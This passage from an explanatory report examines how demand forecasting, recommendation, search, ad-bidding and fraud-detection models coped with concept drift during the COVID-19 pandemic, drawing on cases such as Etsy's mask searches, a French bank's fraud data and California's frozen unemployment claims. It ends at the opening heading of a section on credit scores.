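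*The Pandemic Has Seriously Confused Machine Learning Systems*, Robitzki's Futurism summary of Heaven's article, mentions an online retailer whose AI ordered stock that no longer matched what was selling. This case is even less certain, because Robitzki gives no name, product or date. It could be the sauce supplier's story retold with slight changes, so it shouldn't count as a second failure.

In The Verge's *The algorithms big companies use to manage their supply chains don't work during pandemics* (2020), Joel Beal, co-founder of the analytics company Alloy, described a manufacturer whose product had sold 40% better than usual at a major retailer in March. Because of that rise, the retailer placed a huge order for April. The manufacturer knew that demand had already crashed and told the retailer to buy less, which it did. Beal said he was seeing the same mistake "over and over".

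The timing fits a claim by another consultancy, Oliver Wyman. Its *Machine learning will revolutionize forecasting* reports, based on projects from 2020, that machine-learning systems typically need three to four weeks of data to pick up a change in retail trends. The consultancy presents this as fast, and it is fast for a lasting change. But a system that needs four weeks to pick up a jump in mid-March will order for high demand in mid-April, which was after the jump had ended for the product in Beal's story.

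Walmart was the largest retailer in The Verge's article, but the evidence about it is weak. One supply chain manager, who spoke anonymously because he lacked permission, said the ordering program's recommendations were changing more often and staff were checking them more often, but he didn't say they were wrong. A program whose recommendations change with sales may be working as intended, although frequent large changes make it hard for a buyer to know which recommendation to follow.

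### Forecasts and warehouse limits at Amazon and Ocado

Amazon's forecasting group gave a much more favourable account of its models. *How Amazon Is Reinventing Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2022), a promotional article, reports that toilet paper sales rose 213% at the height of the pandemic. Jenny Freshwater, formerly the company's vice president of forecasting, said that the models could not have anticipated the spike but "reacted quickly to the new demand trend". The article does not include how many days this took or the forecast error. Her team added medical data, COVID case counts and economic data as inputs, and began to produce forecasts for several scenarios. She said that the team had thought of almost all of these changes before the pandemic but had never prioritised them.

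Shortages like those Amazon's customers saw in March can happen even when models react quickly, because a forecast can be right within days while the supplier has nothing left to ship or the warehouse has no room. Amazon's supply-chain scientists described limits on warehouse space in 2022. Before the pandemic, they used a tool for rationing warehouse capacity in about two countries for eight weeks a year, mainly ahead of Black Friday. According to Amazon, the team then used it in about a dozen countries all year round and rebuilt it to favour products that customers needed quickly, such as baby food, over products that could wait, such as camera lenses.

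People also overrode normal stocking rules. In mid-March Amazon announced that it would accept new shipments to its warehouses mostly in six categories, including groceries, baby products and pet supplies. The Markup's *Amazon's shifting definition of what is essential* (2020) reports that by 27 March the company was also admitting other products item by item, without explaining how it chose them, and had postponed the return to normal indefinitely. If a seller of camera lenses ran out of stock, Amazon's sales records for those weeks would understate demand for the lenses, and a model later trained on those records would underestimate it too.

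Ocado, a British online grocer that also sells its technology to other supermarkets, had a similar limit. In early April 2020 it apologised to customers for delays and estimated demand at several times its capacity, according to Warehouse Automation's *Ocado Solutions CEO discusses approach to pandemic and beyond* (2020). When a grocer can fill only a fraction of its orders, its vans and warehouse robots limit total sales, so an error in forecasting total demand hardly shows in the results. Ocado Group says its forecasting models learn continuously from recent data and adapted to lasting changes in customer behaviour. That may well be true, but it gives no error rates to support the claim.

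### Retailers that published more detail

The forecasting team at Bol.com, an online retailer with 12 million customers in the Netherlands and Belgium, spent "months of struggling" before it could produce reasonable forecasts, according to *Forecasting demand at bol.com during the COVID-19 pandemic* by Hristov, Egilsson and colleagues. The team then built an index of how severe the restrictions were, from 0 for none to 12 for the tightest, and added it as an input to all its models. The team found that existing public indices of government restrictions understated how much some measures, such as closing shops or requiring masks on public transport, affected its sales.

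Using the index reduced the mean absolute error, the average size of the forecast's misses, by up to 40% between March 2020 and January 2021. The 40% figure was the best result among several models. The team had shaped the index around sales from the pandemic, so the test was easier than forecasting an unseen month. In live use, someone has to guess next month's restrictions first, so the team built forecasts for several scenarios. The improvement also doesn't show how far the errors had risen. If a model's error had tripled from 10 units to 30, a 40% cut would bring it down to 18, still almost double the old level.

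Wayfair, an American online furniture retailer, also changed how it forecast demand. *Forecasting Demand during COVID* (Alexandrov, Brooks and colleagues, 2021), written by the team that made the change, describes it as a "fundamental revamping". Fildes and colleagues cite the article as a successful example of combining statistical models with executives' judgement. It is a rare case, since they found no published research on how the pandemic had affected forecasting at individual retailers. They suspect that retailers' forecasters were too busy to work with academics and that journals could not keep up with events.

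Because of that gap, most of the published accounts come from companies with products or services to sell. Consultants such as Pactera Edge earn money by repairing failed systems, so they have a reason to talk about failures. Amazon and Ocado sell technology to other companies, so they have a reason to stress how well theirs adapted. Amazon credits its models with improving inventory availability at its grocery service, Amazon Fresh, by 15% after the outbreak, but gives no comparable figure for products that ran out. A retailer whose models had failed badly and stayed broken would have had little reason to publish anything. The cases therefore show how stock and delivery models can fail, but are a poor guide to how often they did.

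Even a complete set of forecast errors would not show how much harm the failures did. Fildes and colleagues give the example of a slow-moving product that sells an average of 0.2 units between an order and the next delivery and comes only in cases of 24. Whether the forecast is off by 150% or 350%, the shop orders one case. For toilet paper in March 2020, a forecast error of that size left the shelf empty within two days.

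## Recommendations, search results and online advertising during lockdown

Online shops also use separate prediction models to choose the products listed beside an item, order search results, and set bids for the advertisements that bring visitors in. Shops see clicks within seconds, so these models had a good chance of recovering quickly from the changes of March 2020.

### Learning from baskets and clicks

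The simplest recommender finds the past orders that contain a product, counts how often each other product appears in them, and shows the most frequent ones on the product's page. Suppose 10,000 orders in the past year included hand sanitizer, and 300 of those also included travel-size shampoo while 100 included paper towels. The hand sanitizer page will suggest the shampoo. Real systems usually also divide these counts by each product's overall popularity, because otherwise common purchases such as toilet paper would be suggested on most pages.

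To refine the list, the shop records which suggestions each visitor saw and clicked, and fits a model that predicts the chance of a click from the visitor's history and the product. It then shows the suggestions with the highest predicted chances.

Under lockdown the same basket led to a different next purchase, which is concept drift. Suppose one week brings another 10,000 orders with hand sanitizer, of which 10 include travel shampoo and 1,500 include paper towels. Paper towels overtake shampoo in the combined counts after about 1,340 new orders, within the first day. The surge in demand supplies the data that corrects the model. When demand falls, there is little new data to correct it. If suitcase sales drop from 200 orders a week to five, a one-year training window still holds 5,200 old baskets after six months of lockdown, against 130 new ones.

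Censored demand affects recommenders too, because shoppers cannot buy paper towels that have sold out. New customers are also a problem because they have no history to predict from. Heaven reports that a large streaming company was having trouble with its recommendations after suddenly gaining many subscribers. The source is again Sharma, the consultant who described the Indian sauce supplier, and he does not name the company or give any figures.

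At an online discussion reported in *Fortune* in September 2020, Tatsiana Maskalevich of the clothing retailer Stitch Fix said that sales of yoga pants, leggings and similar clothes had risen 350% in the last quarter (Pressman, 2020, *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior*). Stitch Fix's algorithms recommend clothes to human stylists, who decide what to send each customer. According to Pressman, the stylists had to anticipate customers' tastes themselves because the algorithms' recommendations no longer matched them. This is a believable account of concept drift, since a customer's purchases of office clothes in January did not show that she would be working from home in April. But the 350% measures the change in demand, not how wrong the recommendations were. Stitch Fix made those sales, so the stylists and the software together must have found much of what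 customers wanted.

The other company was Facebook, whose translation systems had to translate words about COVID that were not in their training data. Joelle Pineau, who helped lead the company's AI research, said it had to stretch the systems to adapt quickly. Pressman's article gives no error rates for these systems either.

### What shoppers meant by "mask"

A search engine for a large shop usually works in two passes. At Etsy, the online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, the first pass picks about a thousand candidates from millions of listings by matching the query to tags, titles and other details that sellers provide. A slower model then ranks those candidates (Etsy, 2020). Such a model learns from what earlier searchers clicked and bought, so if most people who searched for "mask" bought costume masks, it puts costume masks at the top.

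On the morning of 2 April 2020, American media reported that the government was about to recommend wearing face masks in public. Searches for "face masks" on Etsy rose 100-fold within hours and at one point reached nine a second, according to *How selling $133 million worth of face masks in April helps Etsy* (Wahba, 2020). When Etsy's chief executive, Josh Silverman, tried the search himself, many of the results were Halloween masks. By 8:30 he and his team were sorting the top 5,000 results by hand. They moved sellers of cloth masks to the top and sent shoppers to sellers who had confirmed they could fill the orders.

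This is an unusually pure case of concept drift, because the query stayed the same while the products people bought for it changed. Researchers often leave this case out. *Using Interventions to Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Text-Matching Recommendation Systems* (2022) notes that outside events can make a query suddenly popular, but for simplicity it assumes that the products relevant to the query stay the same, whereas on Etsy the query's popularity and the relevant products changed on the same morning.

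At nine searches a second, or 32,400 an hour, Etsy had plenty of fresh clicks to learn from, but more clicks could not solve a second problem. Etsy (2022) later explained that its list of product categories had none for protective face coverings. Sellers must choose a category for each listing, so they had put face coverings under costume masks and other headings, inconsistently. The costume mask category, which was an input to search, kept its name while its contents changed. A model refitted on those records could have counted demand for face coverings as demand for costumes.

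Releasing a new category normally took Etsy about two weeks, including several days of translation and time to rerun its models and rebuild its search indexes. Engineers found manual workarounds, and staff wrote dozens of rules to move more than 220,000 listings into the new category. Etsy has since cut the process to hours but does not report how long the emergency release took.

Etsy still sold 12 million masks worth $133 million in April, about a sixth of its sales that month, so the search problem can't have been ruinous. Nobody has published the share of searches that returned the wrong kind of mask. The episode also brought Etsy many customers its models had little data on. Etsy's 2022 post gives a figure of 6.5 million new buyers in April, while Wahba reports just over 4 million new buyers and 2.5 million who returned after at least a year away, so the post seems to have added the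 two groups together. A single mask purchase gave a recommender almost no evidence of a customer's taste. Even so, 32% of the new customers who bought a mask bought something else within two weeks.

### Amazon's changes

The list of Amazon's most popular searches comes from Nozzle, a London consultancy that runs algorithmic advertising for Amazon sellers. Its chief executive, Rael Cline, called the shift to pandemic goods "an incredible transition in the space of five days". The list doesn't measure how well Amazon answered those searches. Four of the top ten terms for 12–18 April were about masks, and Heaven reports that most people looking for masks bought the same pack of 50, a new best seller. About six weeks after the shift began, Amazon's search was apparently leading people to a product they wanted.

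Cline also noticed that in the spring of 2020 Amazon's algorithms appeared to favour sellers who made their own deliveries. When several sellers offer the same item, Amazon normally favours those who keep their goods in its warehouses and pay it to deliver them, as most independent sellers do. Cline was observing from outside the company, and his description does not show whether a model had failed, Amazon had changed its policy, or its warehouses had run out of room.

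There is good evidence that Amazon deliberately tried to sell less. Bangkok Post's *Amazon Retools With Unusual Goal*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report based on unnamed insiders, says that Amazon removed most of the features that show what other customers also bought, cancelled its Mother's Day and Father's Day promotions, and stopped much of its advertising on Google. Amazon also encouraged sellers to ship their own goods, and one insider said that the share of independent sellers' sales shipped this way rose from about 10% to around 30% within weeks. Self-shipped sales must have grown a great deal, because if they had only held steady, the sellers' other sales would have had to fall by about three-quarters, and Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon Is Trying to Get Shoppers to Buy Less* reports that overall spending on Amazon had gone up.

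Supply limits also explain some of the change. When Amazon's warehouses restricted new shipments mostly to six categories, sellers of other goods had to deliver their own or stop selling once their warehouse stock ran out. Some of Amazon's fast-delivery items had delivery dates more than a month away. A ranking model that used the promised delivery date as an input would have moved self-shipping sellers up the page without being instructed to, and would have been working correctly. The evidence therefore points to both policy and supply as causes, and none of it suggests that a prediction failed.

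The missing recommendations also have more than one cause. Marketplace Pulse reports that Amazon had been replacing them with paid placements since the start of the year, and that in the spring it replaced the rest with book suggestions. CNBC's *How Amazon tried to get shoppers to buy less* reports that delivery speeds were returning to normal after weeks of such measures. Amazon's click records for those weeks contain no responses to suggestions it had stopped showing, so a model fitted to them could wrongly treat the gap as a loss of interest.

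### What a click is worth

Each time a page with advertising space loads, automated bidders compete for the space in an auction that takes a fraction of a second. A common rule multiplies two numbers:

highest bid per click = predicted conversion rate × value of a sale

The conversion rate is the share of clicks that lead to a purchase. If a model predicts a rate of 2% and a sale is worth $50 to the advertiser, the advertiser bids 2% of $50, or $1.00 per click, and expects to break even. If the true rate falls to 0.5% while the prediction stays at 2%, a click is worth only $0.25 and the advertiser is bidding four times that.

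The main cause is concept drift, since the same person searching for the same words became less likely to buy. Cline told Heaven that the promised delivery time had become one of the best predictors of a sale, but sellers' bidding algorithms had not taken it into account. Nozzle was therefore talking to clients about adding it, so that they would not outbid a competitor who could deliver sooner. Censored demand also contributes. Clicks on an advertisement for a sold-out product bring no sales, which can lead a model to rate the advertisement as poor. Google's guide for advertisers, *Managing Search Ads in response to COVID-19*, suggested marking products as out of stock when restocking times were uncertain, and pausing their advertisements if necessary.

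The overpayment lasts until the advertiser has enough sales data to detect the fall in the sales rate, and sales are rare. At the old rate, 100 clicks produce two sales on average, but one or none about 40% of the time. At the same rate, 400 clicks produce eight sales on average and two or fewer only about 1% of the time, so seeing just two would be strong evidence of a fall. By then the advertiser may have paid $400 for sales worth $100. An advertiser with 10,000 clicks a day gets 400 in about an hour, while one with 50 a day needs eight days.

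### Sales that arrive late

The true outcome can also come long after the click. *MTL-MHOL* (2026) examines a public data set from the advertising company Criteo, in which most purchases came within a day of the customer first seeing the advertisement and a few came up to 12 days later. For two other advertisers, the longest delays were about 22 and 18 hours. *TWICE* (2026) follows purchases for up to 30 days and reports that a model built to learn from late purchases raised revenue by 1.9% in a live test.

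Late sales distort the training data because a click that will lead to a purchase tomorrow is counted as a failure today. Yasui and Fujita (2020), in *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback*, call this a feedback shift and correct it by weighting the affected cases differently. As a simplified example, suppose 60% of sales normally arrive on the first day. If 1,000 clicks have brought 12 sales by then, the system divides 12 by 0.6 to predict 20 in total, the usual 2%.

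That correction relies on the old pattern of delays. In *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) use advertising data from the Chinese shopping app Taobao and estimate the delays from historical logs. In a lockdown, customers might hesitate longer, so that only 30% of sales arrive on the first day. The same 1,000 clicks would then bring six early sales, and the system would estimate a rate of 1% and halve its bid, although as many people as before would eventually buy. Luo and colleagues also count a sale as final only if the customer does not ask for a refund, so their complete labels take even longer to arrive.

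In its pandemic guide, Google told advertisers that its automated bidding system, Smart Bidding, responded to volatile markets by itself. In the same passage, it advised them to adjust their targets if conversion rates changed significantly. An advertiser can do that by entering a lower value for a sale, but has to reverse the change once the model catches up, as the table shows for a true rate that has fallen to 0.5%.

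| | Predicted rate | Value entered | Bid | What a click is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model still uses the old rate | 2% | $50 | $1.00 | $0.25 |
| Advertiser lowers the value | 2% | $12.50 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Model catches up, value still low | 0.5% | $12.50 | $0.06 | $0.25 |

Google already let advertisers tell Smart Bidding about an expected change in conversion rates. Google's *Introducing seasonality adjustments for Smart Bidding* (2019) gives the example of a weekend sale that has raised the rate by 50% in the past. Search Engine Land's *Why you shouldn’t use Google Ads’ seasonality adjustments for COVID-19 fluctuations* advised against using the tool in the pandemic, because it was meant for periods of one to seven days. Advertisers also need to know the size and dates of the change in advance. Newer methods for handling sales events also depend on advance knowledge. For example,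 *COTTI* (2026) uses a calendar of events to separate each customer's history into regular and promotional periods, but the pandemic was not on any calendar in advance.

Some advertising changes were made to avoid wording that might upset people, and had nothing to do with predictions. Phrasee, a company whose software writes marketing copy, banned "going viral" and "stock up", and Google advised advertisers to avoid words with double meanings, such as "protection" and "virus". These phrases may have attracted as many clicks as before, and a model fitted to clicks would not have accounted for whether they upset people.

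### Did quick feedback bring quick recovery?

Search Engine Land's *4 things we learned about automated bidding during the pandemic*, a guest article based on conversations with advertising specialists, concludes that Google's Smart Bidding adapted quickly. Peter Oliveira of Google said in the article that the system favoured recent trends over older ones. The article also reports that paused campaigns needed about two weeks to set good bids again, because they had stopped supplying data, while campaigns that had only cut their budgets recovered sooner. This fits the idea that fresh outcomes drive recovery, but the evidence is anecdotal and Google was describing its own product. Firms that paused their advertising were probably also in worse trouble than firms that only cut it.

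*Online Learning for Recommendations at Grubhub* (Egg, 2021) reports a controlled comparison at Grubhub, an American food-delivery company. Refitting the restaurant recommender every day raised the purchase rate by 20.3% over a version that the company never refitted, while weekly refitting raised it by only 2.5%. For this recommender, most of the benefit of new data was gone within a week. The paper mentions the pandemic as one source of drift, along with holidays and changes in what restaurants offer, but does not give the experiment's dates or length. The gain could therefore come mainly from changes unrelated to the pandemic.

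Frequent refitting helps only if the new data carry enough weight. *Information Discovery in e-Commerce* (2024) distinguishes full retraining, which uses all the old data plus the new, from fine-tuning, which trains the old model further on only the new data. Two weeks into lockdown, if a shop retrained every night on two years of records, 98% of the days in its training set would have predated lockdown. With a 30-day window, the share would have been 53%.

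In *The Role of Bias in News Recommendation*, Kolb, Nalis and colleagues (2022) compare a news recommender's performance before and during lockdown. They used a week of clicks from *Der Standard*'s Austrian news site in November 2019 and a week from each of three later waves of infection. For each week they fitted a new model to predict the next article a reader would open. The model's ten suggestions included that article 27.7% of the time in 2019 and 37.4% of the time in late March 2020. Readers had become easier to predict because the average article received 290 clicks, up from 173. The suggestions also became more alike, with the overlap between their keywords rising about fourteenfold.

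By the third wave most of that overlap had disappeared, but the model's success rate was still 38.2%, so the narrower choice of topics can't be the whole explanation. Kolb and colleagues trained and tested each model on the same week, so their results show that a model with a week of lockdown data could do well, but not how badly the 2019 model would have done in March. The 2019 model would have had little data on how people read COVID news, because only 127 of the 13.7 million clicks in its week went to articles classed as related to COVID.

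Other models had to wait for such data, as Hollister had expected, and a practitioner interviewed for *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* (2023) described this happening at her company. Recovery could be slow even when outcomes were known quickly. Instacart learned within hours whether a shopper had found an item, but its metric was still eight points below normal in June, partly because shops were still short of goods.

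Some models of how often people shop may have become accurate again without repair because customers returned to their old habits. *Evaluating Amazon Effects and the Limited Impact of COVID-19* (2025), a study of American customers' purchase histories, found that people bought from Amazon on about 0.56 more days a month than the earlier trend predicted, and that this number later returned to the trend. The study does not examine whether customers went back to buying the same things.

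Airbnb, the home-rental company, had a slower recovery and a more lasting change. Its finance team forecasts how far ahead guests book, because the company counts the revenue only when they travel. Airbnb knows this gap as soon as a guest books, but Harrison Katz, who leads the team, writes in *What COVID did to our forecasting models* that the repaired model needed several months of pandemic data before it could work at all. In a test from July 2020 to March 2021, the earlier model's 80% prediction ranges contained the true value only 54% of the time, compared with almost 80% for the new model's. By late 2021 the number of bookings had largely recovered, but guests were still booking closer to their trips than before the pandemic.

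## Fraud detection when everyone's spending changed

A card issuer has to approve or refuse each payment at once but may wait weeks to learn whether it was fraudulent, whereas an online shop knows within seconds whether a visitor clicked on a suggestion. In the spring of 2020, issuers were approving and refusing payments with models fitted to customers who travelled, ate out and did most of their shopping in person.

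### How a model scores a payment

A fraud model receives each payment as a row of numbers. Some describe the payment, such as its amount and currency, and others let the model compare it with the customer's history, such as her average spending over the past month or the time since she last used the card. According to *Authorization Management*, Visa's 2020 guide for card issuers, the network's own score combines more than 500 such attributes in about a millisecond.

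*The impact of machine learning on UK financial services* (Buchanan and Wright, 2021) describes how banks train a classifier on past payments labelled as fraud or not fraud. A new payment gets a high score if it resembles the known frauds. Analysts can also fit an anomaly detector to genuine payments alone, which gives a high score to any payment far from them. If a customer's payments average $40 with a standard deviation of $20, a payment of $180 is seven standard deviations above her average.

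Unusual payments are suspicious only while few honest customers make them. Suppose that 20% of frauds, but only 1% of genuine payments, are large first purchases from an unfamiliar online shop. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, about 2% of these purchases are fraud. If lockdown raises their share of genuine payments from 1% to 5%, that figure falls to 0.4%, but a model fitted before lockdown still gives them the same score. This change, called concept drift, can happen even if fraudsters behave exactly as before.

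In a normal week, a few honest customers' spending looks unusual, for example because they have moved house or gone on holiday. In the spring of 2020, a great many honest customers' spending looked unusual at once. In Latin America alone, 13 million Visa cardholders paid online for the first time in the first quarter of that year.

### Three times as many false alarms

The table shows what happens if the false-alarm rate, the share of genuine payments that a model flags, rises from 1% to 3%. It assumes a million payments, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are fraudulent, and a model that catches 80% of the frauds.

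| Per million payments | False-alarm rate 1% | False-alarm rate 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 800 | 800 |
| Genuine payments flagged | 9,990 | 29,970 |
| All alerts | 10,790 | 30,770 |
| Share of alerts that are fraud | 7.4% | 2.6% |

The model still flags 800 frauds, so a bank that tracked only this number would see nothing wrong. But if its staff can check only 10,790 alerts and pick them at random from the 30,770, they will find about 280 of the 800 frauds. The bank can raise the score at which it flags a payment, but it will then miss more fraud. It can also refuse every flagged payment automatically, but it will then turn away almost 30,000 genuine ones.

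The assumed fraud rate of 0.1% is realistic. According to the European Central Bank's *Card fraud in Europe declined notably in 2021*, 0.026% of European card payments in 2020 were fraudulent. Attempts were more common, since banks block some of them. British banks stopped about two-thirds of attempted unauthorised fraud by value that year, according to their trade association, UK Finance. If banks across Europe stopped the same proportion by number, about 0.08% of attempted payments were fraudulent.

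### Outcomes that arrive weeks later

A customer who finds a payment she didn't make disputes it with her bank, which reverses it (a chargeback). She may not notice the payment until her next statement, and the bank counts it as genuine in the meantime.

This label delay hides increases in missed fraud. Suppose customers report a quarter of missed frauds within two weeks, and a model that used to miss 200 a week begins to miss 400. Two weeks later the bank knows of 100, which looks like an improvement on the usual 200. Analysts will see that missed fraud has doubled only if they compare the 100 with the 50 they would normally know about after two weeks.

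Wrongly refused customers are harder to count because a refused payment cannot lead to a chargeback. The customer may phone the bank, use another card or give up. If analysts record refused payments as fraud, the next model will flag similar honest purchases. If they leave refused payments out, the model will have few examples of honest purchases of that kind. Instacart had the same problem with products it had hidden from its app.

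*Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) notes that researchers mostly diagnosed drift in card fraud only after a system's error rate had risen. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) points out that analysts can study alerts, the top-scoring 1% of payments, immediately, but confirmed frauds only in retrospect. In 2020 Visa advised issuers to move from monthly reports to weekly or even daily ones and to track approval and refusal rates. A jump in refusals would have warned an issuer that something had changed, but would not have shown how many refusals were mistakes.

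### Accounts from Featurespace and Visa

Featurespace, a British company that sells fraud-detection software, reported little damage. Its founder, David Excell, told Heaven in the spring of 2020 that people were still shopping on Amazon and subscribing to Netflix. They had stopped buying expensive items and spending in new places, two habits that tend to raise suspicion. He called the change "a contraction of their old habits". Featurespace's engineers had to adjust the models only for a surge in purchases of garden equipment and power tools. This is the vendor's own account, and Excell gave no false-alarm rates from before or after the adjustment.

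Visa was more worried, warning in a guide that tools built to find out-of-pattern spending might produce many more false alarms in a crisis, when "almost all spending is out-of-pattern". This was a warning, not a measurement, and the same guide advertises Visa's scoring and consulting services. Both accounts could be right about different customers, since Excell's fits people who already shopped online and now did less of everything else, and Visa's fits people who had never paid online before.

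Visa also reported that genuine spending in shops and across borders had fallen sharply while suspicious activity there had held steady, and concluded that "fraudsters aren't staying home". But Visa counted payments as suspicious if they had high risk scores, whether or not fraud was confirmed. If unusual genuine spending was raising scores, as the guide warned, some of those payments were false alarms.

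### A 2018 model on 2020 payments

In *Comparative Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Methods for Fraud Detection*, Thimonier, Popineau and colleagues (2023) fitted a classifier to three-quarters of a major French bank's online card payments from 2018, separately for two countries. They then tested it on the remaining 2018 payments and on payments from 2020. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random fraud above a random genuine payment, where 0.5 is guessing. It fell from 0.90 on the 2018 payments to 0.66 on the 2020 payments in one country, and from 0.94 to 0.76 in the other.

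The model's performance fell most among the payments it ranked as most suspicious. Thimonier and colleagues set the cut-off so that the model flagged as many payments as there were frauds. In the first country, about 22% of the flagged payments were fraudulent in 2018, compared with 0.7% in 2020.

Anomaly detectors should work better when only criminals change their behaviour, because the description of normal spending stays valid. In 2020 normal spending changed too. The AUC of a detector that measures a payment's distance from the nearest genuine ones fell from 0.69 to 0.56 in the first country and from 0.66 to 0.49 in the second. The AUC of two other detectors barely changed, but it had been only 0.52 to 0.65 before.

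Lockdown is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The test spans two years, and Thimonier and colleagues merged two data sets, one for 2018–19 and one for 2020–21, so differences in how the bank compiled them may have contributed. Companies also don't normally go that long without retraining a fraud model. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) reports that they retrain fraud models more often than other models because criminals keep adapting.

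Even without a pandemic, retraining doesn't fully stop a fraud model's performance from declining. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) follows a fraud model through four successive periods. Without retraining, its F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alerts that are right, fell by 24%. Retrained versions scored 6% to 10% higher but also declined.

### Refused payments and fraud losses in 2020

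Few figures exist on how often issuers refused honest customers. The payments consultancy CMSPI estimated that 85% of attempted online payments went through, against 97% in shops, according to American Banker's *New fraud controls increased false declines online*. CMSPI estimated that false positives made up about 20% of online refusals, or 3% of all online attempts, and blamed banks for tightening their controls too far. The article gives no comparable figure for 2019, so it doesn't show how much the pandemic raised the rate.

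Some of the gap in approval rates between online and shop payments was routine. Visa wrote that some of its European clients routinely declined up to 20% of online payments and almost none made face to face. Drechny, of the merchants' group MAG, said in American Banker's *Did coronavirus permanently increase merchants' transaction costs?* that online approval rates had sunk as low as 80% for some retailers, compared with the typical 95% for payments with the card present. He gave no earlier online figure.

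Refusals would also have risen without any change in the models or cut-offs. A CMSPI opinion piece in Payments Dive pointed out that online payments are refused more often, so refusals rise as people do more of their shopping online. On CMSPI's figures, the rise in the online share of American retail from 11.8% to 16.1% would have raised the overall refusal rate from 4.4% to 4.9%. This estimate is rough because it treats shares of spending as shares of payments.

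CMSPI also estimated that retailers lost about $30 billion in online sales in 2020 to refused payments of every kind, including those refused because of empty accounts or technical faults. False positives would account for about $6 billion of that if they made up a fifth of the value as well as a fifth of the refusals, and less if some customers paid another way.

Missed fraud does not seem to have risen sharply. The ECB reports that the value of European card payments fell 6.9% in 2020 and the value of card fraud fell 7.7%, so fraud's share of spending barely changed. The collapse of travel helped, since fraud on payments outside the European payments area fell by around 30%. Fraud's share then fell from 0.036% in 2020 to 0.028% in 2021, but banks had meanwhile introduced stronger identity checks for online payments under EU rules, so the drop is not evidence that the models had recovered.

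### Criminals who changed their methods

A refitted fraud model can catch up with honest customers' new habits because those customers were not reacting to the model, but criminals look for whatever the current controls miss. In Britain, UK Finance reports that losses from contactless card fraud fell 22% in 2020, probably because lockdown gave thieves fewer chances to use lost and stolen cards. Meanwhile, cases of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks a customer into sending money, rose 22% to almost 150,000. Cases in which the criminal posed as a trusted organisation almost doubled. Some of these criminals sent fake offers of government support or demanded payment for a vaccine appointment.

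A model that looks for strangers using a customer's card is little help against these scams, because the real customer makes the payment. Refitting it on more recent card payments would not change that. Card fraud itself did not rise sharply. *Payment card fraud major cause of losses in 2020*, a summary of UK Finance's annual figures, reports that cases rose 3% while losses fell 7%. It says UK Finance attributed the smaller average loss to faster detection by issuers.

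Adapting a fraud model to honest customers' new spending can also make fraud easier. Once the model has learned that large first purchases from unfamiliar shops are common, it gives a lower fraud score to a thief who makes one with a stolen card number. The lower score is right on average for such purchases, so the bank needs other evidence, such as a code sent to the customer's phone, to distinguish thieves from customers.

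### Frozen unemployment benefits in California

Benefit offices had to screen for fraud while the number of applicants rose sharply. Evermore testified to Congress that weekly new unemployment claims in the United States rose from 211,000 to 6.6 million during March 2020. In California, weekly claims rose from the usual 40,000 to an average of 500,000 over the first two months, according to *The 2022-23 Budget* (2022), a report by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan adviser.

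California's Employment Development Department checked applicants' identities against government records and sent about 40% of applications to its staff for review. At the usual volume, this meant about 2,300 applications a day, close to the 2,000 that staff could handle. From May to July 2020, it meant 24,000 a day, and by September the backlog had reached 1.7 million claims. A team appointed by the governor found that staff uncovered one fraudulent claim for every 500 flagged (0.2%), compared with 2.6% in the worse case of the card example. The surge in applications caused the backlog, but the identity check was longstanding and a poor way to find fraud.

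The design of a new federal programme for self-employed workers led to most of the suspected fraud. Applicants could backdate their claims, so a first payment could be worth several thousand dollars, and the department had no payroll records or former employers to check against. It suspected $18.7 billion of fraud in this programme and $1.3 billion in the regular state one, which it ran during the same recession. Fraudulent claims fell dramatically after the department stopped backdating claims automatically, a rule change that didn't require a better model.

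The department's attempts to stop fraud then affected many honest claimants. In September 2020, Bank of America froze 344,000 of the debit cards it had issued for benefits. The department had no plan for unfreezing the cards of legitimate claimants, according to an audit quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California failed to heed warnings of unemployment benefit fraud for months* (2021). In December, the department hired Pondera, a Thomson Reuters business, to score nearly 10 million older claims. Around New Year, it stopped paying claims with suspicious scores without warning the claimants.

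News reports at the time, including ABC10's *State analyst questions EDD decision to suspend 1.4 million accounts*, put the number of frozen accounts at 1.4 million. The Legislative Analyst's Office later gave 1.1 million, of which at least 600,000 proved legitimate. According to KQED, a little over 300,000 people had sent in the documents needed to reactivate their accounts as of late January 2021. The Legislative Analyst's Office told legislators in September 2022 that the 600,000 got their accounts back only after weeks of missed payments.

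At least 55% of the flagged claims were therefore false alarms. If every claim that Pondera did not flag was honest, about 6% of honest claims were flagged. A far larger share of alerts was correct than in the card example, because fraud was far more common among these claims. But the false alarms did more harm, because these claimants lost their income, while a cardholder whose payment fails can often use another card.

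Not all of the other 500,000 were frauds. The department counted state claims as fraudulent if the worker did not confirm their identity when asked. Some of these workers had already used up their benefits and had no reason to reply, and others may have given up after failing to get through. The Legislative Analyst's Office suggested that actual fraud in the state programme could have been as low as $100 million, a thirteenth of the official estimate. A model trained on the department's labels would have learned partly to predict which workers would not respond to an identity check.

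The freeze is weak evidence that the pandemic broke a deployed model, because the department bought the scores nine months after claims surged. The department harmed honest claimants mainly by stopping payments before asking for proof. If it had used the same scores but asked first, most of them would have had to pass an identity check but would not have lost weeks of income.

The California State Auditor (2021) also found that the department did not measure how well any of its fraud tools worked. In its reply, the Employment Development Department (2021) said that the state had gone from record employment to record unemployment "seemingly overnight". That sudden change explains the backlog but not the lack of measurement, since staff had been reviewing claims by hand long before the pandemic.

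Estimating false alarms nationwide would require knowing how many claims were fraudulent. In *Data Indicate Substantial Levels of Fraud during the Pandemic* (2022), GAO, the federal government's auditor, found substantial fraud but concluded that no available measure reliably showed its full extent.

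## Credit scores and loan-loss models under payment relief

A lender may wait two years to learn that a borrower has stopped repaying. In the spring of 2020, relief programmes changed how American lenders recorded such borrowers. Unemployment reached 14.8% in April, the highest since the Great Depression, yet average credit scores rose.

### How past repayment becomes a score

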